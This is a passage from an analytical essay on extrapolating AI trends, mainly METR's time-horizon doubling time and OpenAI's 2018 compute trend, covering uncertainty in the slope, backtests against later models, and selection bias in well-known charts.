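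METR concludes that the slope matters far more than the level, which is true when both are off by the same factor. But METR's estimates of the level are less certain than its estimate of the slope. Its individual horizons are typically uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, whereas the upper end of its interval for the doubling time, 240 days, is only 16% above the estimate of 207. In the example, a 16% longer doubling time delays the crossing by about 0.8 years, not much more than the 0.6 years from a level that is off by a factor of two.

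*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post, reaches a similar result in a reanalysis that carries the uncertainty in human task times through to the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, which would move the crossing date in METR's example by at most half a year. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the date by about 0.7 years. METR may also have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could bias the slope, but the post lacked the data to test this.

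Distant crossing dates are so uncertain because the growth rate can change after the last data point, not because of measurement error in the slope. More careful analysis of the existing data will not reduce that risk.

### From the slope's interval to the forecast's

Kwa and colleagues give an interval only two years wide for an event four years away. They explain that it is this narrow because their analysis assigns little probability to doubling times much longer than eight months.

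The central forecast date implies that the fitted line was at about one hour when OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, roughly half of o3's measured horizon. The line would then need 7.4 more doublings to reach the threshold. With doubling times of 166 and 240 days, the ends of METR's 95% interval, it would cross in August 2028 and March 2030 respectively. The published interval for the date is only a little wider, so it mostly reflects uncertainty about the past slope.

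We can roughly correct the interval using METR's remark that omitted factors make up the "majority" of the uncertainty. If that means more than half of the variance, and the omitted factors are independent of the rest, the full interval is at least √2 times as wide, or nearly three years instead of two. The range is far wider under the looser statement in METR's summary, which was "fairly confident" of a trend of around one to four doublings a year. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour in February 2025, the horizon would reach one month at the end of 2026 with four doublings a year, and in mid-2032 with one.

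That range of five and a half years has received too little attention. It reflects what METR believed about the trend, which the bootstrap interval does not. A prediction interval of the kind described in the previous section would also be closer to that range than the bootstrap interval is.

### Past the longest task

Growth from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, and 3.4 of them lie above 16 hours, where METR calls its measurements unreliable.

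The limit follows from METR's definition of a horizon as the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Estimating that length requires plenty of tasks around it, including some that the model fails. METR estimates that 31 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set take people eight hours or more. Once a model succeeds on most of those, the assumed shape of the success curve largely determines where it crosses 50%. The newest points on the chart are then partly extrapolations, which is why METR found that its results grew more sensitive to analysis choices as AI models approached the top of the range.

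METR added longer tasks in its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America, but month-long tasks would be harder to add. Having four people attempt each of four such tasks would take 2,672 hours in total, more than the 2,529 hours of all human attempts in the original paper. Kwa and colleagues write that realistic long tasks often require people to grade the results by hand.

Another problem is that nobody has settled what a horizon of months or years would measure. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR calls speculation about such horizons "fraught". Its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work involves other people. An AI model with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or with none at all, and METR has no tasks that distinguish the two.

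Some forecasters use another score to estimate horizons above the ceiling of what METR can measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available AI models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is a reasonable way to get a number, but Todd's estimate is not another data point for the trend, because he applied the rule to models beyond the measurable range it came from.

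### From a score to real work

Even if an AI model's one-month horizon were measured reliably, a company might still be unable to hand it a month of work. At a 50% success rate, half of the attempts fail, and METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. Horizons at 80% success are about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If both keep doubling every 207 days, the 80% horizon would reach a month about 16 months after the 50% horizon does.

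A model's time horizon also depends on whose times define the scale and on the type of task. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software on a few real issues, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held for long tasks, a horizon of 167 contractor hours would be only 9 to 33 hours for people who know the code. On tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

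Gaps like these are errors in the level. If the ratio between measured and real-world ability stays fixed, they delay the crossing by a few doublings but don't change the slope, so even a very large gap changes the forecast only modestly. Whether real-world ability grows at the same rate as measured ability is a harder question.

Kwa and colleagues have some evidence that the trend might also hold on messier tasks. They scored their longer tasks by how many of 16 features of real work each one had, then split them into a messier and a cleaner half. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both halves. But none of the tasks had more than 8 of the features, and they estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. The comparison therefore doesn't include the kind of work that the forecast is meant to cover.

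Naam thinks that real-world ability is growing much more slowly. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from the Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest.

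The size of the gap is less damaging than it looks. Naam acknowledges that experts working faster than METR's typical professional could account for a factor of up to ten, and his benchmark figures are inferred rather than measured. For OpenAI, the inferred horizon is almost 9 hours, while the longest 80% horizon he reports from METR's own chart is 4 hours. The slower growth is a more serious objection because it concerns the slope. Four months is a short period, though, and staff who see AI models improve may give them harder work, which would hold the success rate down. But these data are closer than METR's tasks to what people want to forecast, and a longer series could show that the benchmark slope doesn't apply to this kind of work.

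Changing the type of task can matter more than changing its length. In METR's November update, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Lewis argues more generally that a point on a score, unlike a degree on a thermometer, doesn't represent the same amount everywhere on the scale, so a score can rise at a steady rate even when ability doesn't.

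### The case for starting from the trend

The extrapolation still has some value despite these problems. A fitted trend gives forecasters a starting point that anyone can check. It commits them to a number for a given date, so the forecast can be publicly shown to be wrong, unlike "soon" or "not for a long time". The AI Futures Project called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", which can be true even if the benchmark has every flaw described above.

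Using the trend as the default forecast also gives a way to test arguments for departing from it. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers). Those arguments implied that a horizon of eight hours by August was possible, but GPT-5 fell well short of that. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He needed the earlier trend to conclude that progress had been somewhat faster than before but not much faster.

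The METR researcher who wrote the note on limitations defends the paper on similar grounds. He thinks the important numbers were the slope of the long-run trend and the crossing date it implies, which he rounds to 2030, not the horizon of any particular AI model. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but the forecast is still conditional, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

### What a causal account adds

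A fitted slope measures how fast the horizon grew. A causal account also specifies what would change that pace, and in which direction, so it can match the fitted trend at every past data point and still give a different forecast for next year.

METR's first paper gives some reasons why the trend in time horizons might change. The compute used to train the most impressive language models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and Kwa and colleagues doubted that companies could add many more orders of magnitude within five years. Training models to act as agents might explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024, but it could be a one-off gain that ends once companies have found the easy improvements. Kwa and colleagues also thought AI would likely automate much of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. That threshold lies between their last data point and the one-month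 horizon they extrapolated to, so they extended a straight line through a region where they expected the trend to bend.

METR looked for this bend in a 2026 investigation at Anthropic. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and found that its test scores had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out additional computing power as the explanation. It judged that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't have sustained it for so long. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

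If that is right, progress without AI assistance would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before, and the future pace depends on how much better AI models become at research. According to Naam, however, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. If inputs are the main cause, the line should flatten when companies can no longer increase their budgets so quickly. Both explanations fit the same steeper line, but only AI assistance gives a reason to expect it to keep getting steeper. Even then, a doubling of speed alone doesn't establish that an explosion will follow, because that would require each improvement to speed up the next one enough to offset the growing difficulty of research.

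The causal account depends on evidence for its links, and most of that evidence is secret. Anthropic redacted the findings that METR considered most convincing, saying they could help competitors. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". Mother Jones quotes Cotra, whose warning was among the starkest, as saying that the public debate most needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Outsiders can refit a line to published scores in an afternoon, but they have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure.

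## How extrapolated AI trends have turned out

Two AI trends are old enough and well enough documented for their extrapolations to be checked against what followed. In 2018, OpenAI published a doubling time of 3.4 months for the compute used to train the largest AI models, but growth then slowed sharply. The time horizon has grown faster than the 207-day doubling time that METR published in 2025.

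### OpenAI's compute trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. It fitted this trend to 15 AI models, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. The growth figure compares AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in October 2017.

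OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main part of the same post, describes the methods. OpenAI counted the arithmetic operations in each training run where it could. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. It aimed for accuracy within a factor of 2 to 3. That was enough, because overestimating AlphaGo Zero's compute threefold would have lowered the doubling time between the two end points only from 3.7 to 3.4 months.

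The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for later AI models with a projection that extends the slope from AlphaGo Zero, which used about 1.5 × 10²³ operations.

| AI model | Release | Estimated operations | Operations on OpenAI's slope | Slope too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 300 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10³¹ | 50,000 |

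Extending the trend to November 2026 gives 7 × 10³² training operations, over a million times as many as Grok 4 used. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Training compute doubled about every 7.9 months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4.

OpenAI did not predict any of these numbers. It asked readers to prepare for much more capable systems "as long as this trend continues", and wrote that past trends cannot show how long a trend will last. But it also thought the trend could continue for several more years, and that absolute limits were far away because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It estimated that the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars. Growing from $5 million to $1 trillion takes 17.6 doublings, so at one doubling every 3.4 months the trend would reach that limit in five years, or in about six if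 chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective every year.

Carey (2018) made the argument from cost in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, within two months of OpenAI's post, and that argument held up much better than the slope did.

### Why the slope was too steep

OpenAI's trend line fit the data from its own period well. An appendix to *Compute Trends* repeats the fit with 31 AI models from the same years and gets a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. The problem was that a single line averaged over differences in the data.

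*Compute Trends* splits the data into two groups. Training compute for most AI models had a doubling time of just under six months, both before and after 2016. In late 2015, a few companies began to train much larger models, which started 100 to 1,000 times above the existing trend. A single line fitted to both groups is steeper because of this one-off jump.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. Growth of 300,000-fold is 18.2 doublings. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the 61 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero account for 10.7 of them. The other 7.5 doublings are a factor of 180, which is within the range for the jump. The explanation is still uncertain, because the members of the large-scale group were chosen by intuition and a numerical rule for them was found afterwards. The paper also describes the distinction as uncertain.

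AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master also had high leverage, because they were large and came at the end of the sample. Epoch AI found that the two "single-handedly warp the trend", making growth look faster before their release and slower after it. Its estimate for frontier growth since 2018 is 3.3-fold a year with them and 4.2-fold without them.

The appendix also shows that a trend with a high R-squared may not continue. A line fitted to only the seven large-scale AI models from 2015 to 2017 has a doubling time of 3.0 months (interval 2.1 to 3.5 months) and an R-squared of 0.95, the highest in its table. For the 15 large-scale models that followed, the doubling time was 8.7 months.

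### Extrapolating from the slow years

Forecasters who extended the slowdown would instead have predicted too little training compute. *Compute Trends* cites an analysis that found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020, when the record barely rose. Doubling every two years from GPT-3 gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations in July 2025, and Grok 4 used almost 300 times that many.

The paper's trend line for large-scale AI models, fitted to 16 of them, also rose too slowly. It has a doubling time of 9.9 months, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1, and reaches 8 × 10²³ operations in early 2022. By the release of GPT-4, it would have reached 2 × 10²⁴, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A doubling time of 7.7 months gives hardly more. GPT-4 was the largest AI model of its time, so it would probably have been above even an accurate trend line, but not by a factor of ten. The paper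 had warned that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

The trend fitted to the broadest sample has been the most accurate. In 2022, the paper's line through 98 AI models since 2010 implied growth of 4.4-fold a year. Epoch AI found 4.1-fold with data up to May 2024, and its *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4-fold as of September 2025. These estimates share most of their data, so they were bound to be similar. The estimate from only the AI models released between February 2022 and May 2024 is also 4.4-fold, but its 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 11.8, which includes even OpenAI's slope of 11.5-fold a year.

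Epoch AI also ran a small backtest, extrapolating from GPT-3 to the two largest AI models of 2023. It used growth rates of 4-fold and 5-fold a year, which it had estimated partly from the AI models it was trying to predict. It also reported that a forecaster before GPT-3 would have found rates of 3.2-fold a year for all notable AI models and 6.9-fold a year for frontier models. The last two rows below use these earlier rates.

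| Growth per year | GPT-4 (estimate 2 × 10²⁵) | Gemini Ultra (estimate 5 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5-fold | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.2-fold | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9-fold | 7 × 10²⁵ | 27 × 10²⁵ |

The forecast for Gemini Ultra based only on the earlier data spans a factor of 15. That range includes the actual outcome, but also many other possible ones.

In May 2024, Epoch AI recommended expecting training compute to grow 4- to 5-fold a year. This forecast allows a fairer test because Grok 4 came out 14 months later. Extending those rates from Gemini Ultra gives 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations for July 2025, and the estimate for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶, falls within that range. The same rates imply a run of at least 2 × 10²⁷ operations by July 2026, but Epoch AI listed none that large. Growth may have slowed, or companies may not have disclosed enough about their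 newest models for anyone to estimate their compute.

### METR's slope since April 2025

The newest AI model in METR's first fit was o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The table shows that horizon extrapolated with Kwa and colleagues' estimated doubling time of 207 days and with 166 days, the fast end of their interval.

| AI model | Days after o3 | Doubling every 207 days | Doubling every 166 days | METR's estimate |
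|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 113 | 2.7 hours | 2.9 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 222 | 3.9 hours | 4.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 295 | 4.9 hours | 6.3 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 505 | 9.9 hours | 15 hours | about 40 hours |

The last estimate, from METR's November 2026 update with longer tasks, is second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a work week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figures in the table give a similar pace, with the horizon rising from 110 minutes to 40 hours in 505 days, or doubling every 3.7 months.

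All four AI models beat even the fast forecast, but the first two did so by margins well within METR's measurement error. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is also very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The forecast of 6.3 hours is inside that interval, and the forecast of 4.9 hours is just below it. Lee concluded in April 2026 that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra is roughly right, most of the acceleration was real.

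METR's changes to its method don't explain the gap. On the enlarged task set, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes, which raises every forecast by only 10%. The March 2026 correction made the gap smaller.

The starting point matters more, and starting from o3 makes the slope look more accurate. METR's fitted line was at only about one hour when o3 came out. Extending that line gives 2.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.4 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which increases the forecast error to a factor of more than four for the first and seven for the second.

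A forecast interval for a random walk with drift would have done better than the interval for the slope. If the walk starts from o3 and has shocks of 0.7 doublings a year, the low end of what METR's first fit implies, the 95% interval is about 1.8 to 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.4 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. One outcome falls inside its interval and the other is right at the edge. Most readers in 2025 would have considered intervals this wide useless.

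The growth is also limited to some kinds of task. Newsroom America reports that the exponential trend continued on tasks where a computer can check success. On one of the tasks that called for judgement, scoring philosophical arguments, the AI models did worse than people.

### A backtest with the worked example

The six AI models in the worked example and the two that followed are enough for a small backtest. Each row below forecasts one AI model using only those released before it. The first set of forecasts uses all the earlier models from GPT-4 onwards, and the second leaves out GPT-4, so its data begin in February 2025.

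| Forecast for | Line from GPT-4 onwards | Line from February 2025 onwards | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.6 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.7 hours | 8.9 hours | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 hours | 42 hours | about 40 hours |

Forecasts from the longer record are typically wrong by a factor of 1.6, and all of them are too low. Those from the shorter record are typically wrong by a factor of 1.3, with some too high and others too low.

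The forecast of 42 hours rests on six AI models from a single year, and its accuracy is largely luck, so it doesn't show that short records forecast better. Trends fitted to short records also adjust quickly when the pace changes permanently, as seems to have happened here. In the compute data, however, the steep stretch from 2015 to 2017 was temporary, and a forecaster who relied on the most recent points would have done worst. At the time, forecasters could not have told from either data set whether the change was temporary or permanent.

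### Trend fits against expert judgement

People who departed from the trend have a mixed record too. In 2018, OpenAI's Greg Brockman used the growth in compute to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible, as Garfinkel recounts in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. Garfinkel replied that the same data could just as easily support the opposite view. One reason is that if the progress since 2012 took a 300,000-fold increase in compute, and compute can't keep growing at that rate, progress should slow down. Compute growth did slow, but AI models kept improving, so neither reading of the trend was a good guide to capabilities.

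*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that the time horizon was growing about 10-fold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning would by then take up a sizeable share of compute spending, leaving less room to scale it up. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still 10-fold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, though the forecast period runs through 2027.

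The best recent comparison comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. On the company's internal version of the Capabilities Index, the speed-up since October 2025 is 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A straight line fitted up to October 2025 would have assumed a ratio of 1. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Greenblatt's judgement therefore improved on the straight line, but it still fell below METR's whole interval. (If he meant only the speed-up due to AI, METR's best guess for that is about 1.7, which is also higher.)

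However, this result depends on unreleased AI models. The Indian Express mentions three that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi acknowledges that with public models alone, one could argue that progress took a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. The straight line would then perform fairly well in a backtest on public models but poorly in one that included the unreleased models.

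The choice of measure can also change whether a forecast looks too slow or too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in 2025, assumed very fast progress. Zvi, who judges it by benchmark scores and research speed, considers METR's finding at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. Naam judges it by everyday use, and his figures from inside OpenAI show far slower progress than the scenario predicted.

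### How much a few cases can show

Suppose an analyst claims that a method's intervals contain the outcome at least 90% of the time. If the forecasts are independent, it takes 29 successes in a row to support the claim at the usual 5% level, because 29 is the smallest n for which 0.9ⁿ is below 0.05. Five successes in a row would not rule out a true rate as low as 55% at that level.

Failures are more informative than successes, because two independent 95% intervals should both miss only once in 400 attempts. METR's interval for the doubling time clearly missed the pace that followed. The interval for compute, 2.8 to 6.2 months, also missed if growth is measured from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, but it contains Epoch AI's estimate for frontier growth since 2018, which is equivalent to a doubling time of 5.8 months. These results are decent evidence that an interval for a past slope is too narrow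 to serve as a forecast, but they don't show how wide the right interval would be.

The forecasts in this section are also far from independent. Three of the four misses in the METR table are later measurements from a series that started ahead of its trend and kept moving further ahead, and the measurements use overlapping tasks. If the errors of five such forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, the forecasts provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. The record for AI consists mainly of two well-known charts, compared with the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data.

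Famous trends are a biased sample. If 20 research groups each estimated a growth rate, with a true doubling time of six months in every case and a standard error of 20% on each slope, the steepest slope would on average be 37% too steep, giving a doubling time of about 4.4 months. If that chart became the famous one, its trend would appear to slow down afterwards even though the true growth rate hadn't changed. OpenAI's chart fits this pattern, since it included only well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. METR's trend became just as famous and then sped up, so selection can't be the only explanation. People also remember the trends that succeeded or failed conspicuously and forget the many that did neither.

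Forecasts of benchmark scores would supply more cases. Kwa and colleagues note that Owen (2024) and Pimpale and colleagues (2025) have used compute and other metrics to make such forecasts. But benchmarks have their own selection problem, because their designers often keep only the questions that the best current AI models get wrong. Some of those wrong answers are bad luck, so the next AI models will tend to score higher even without any real improvement, and a line through the first few scores will be too steep. Kwa and colleagues add that AI models reach the top of each new benchmark sooner than the last, which leaves less and less time for a forecast to turn out wrong.
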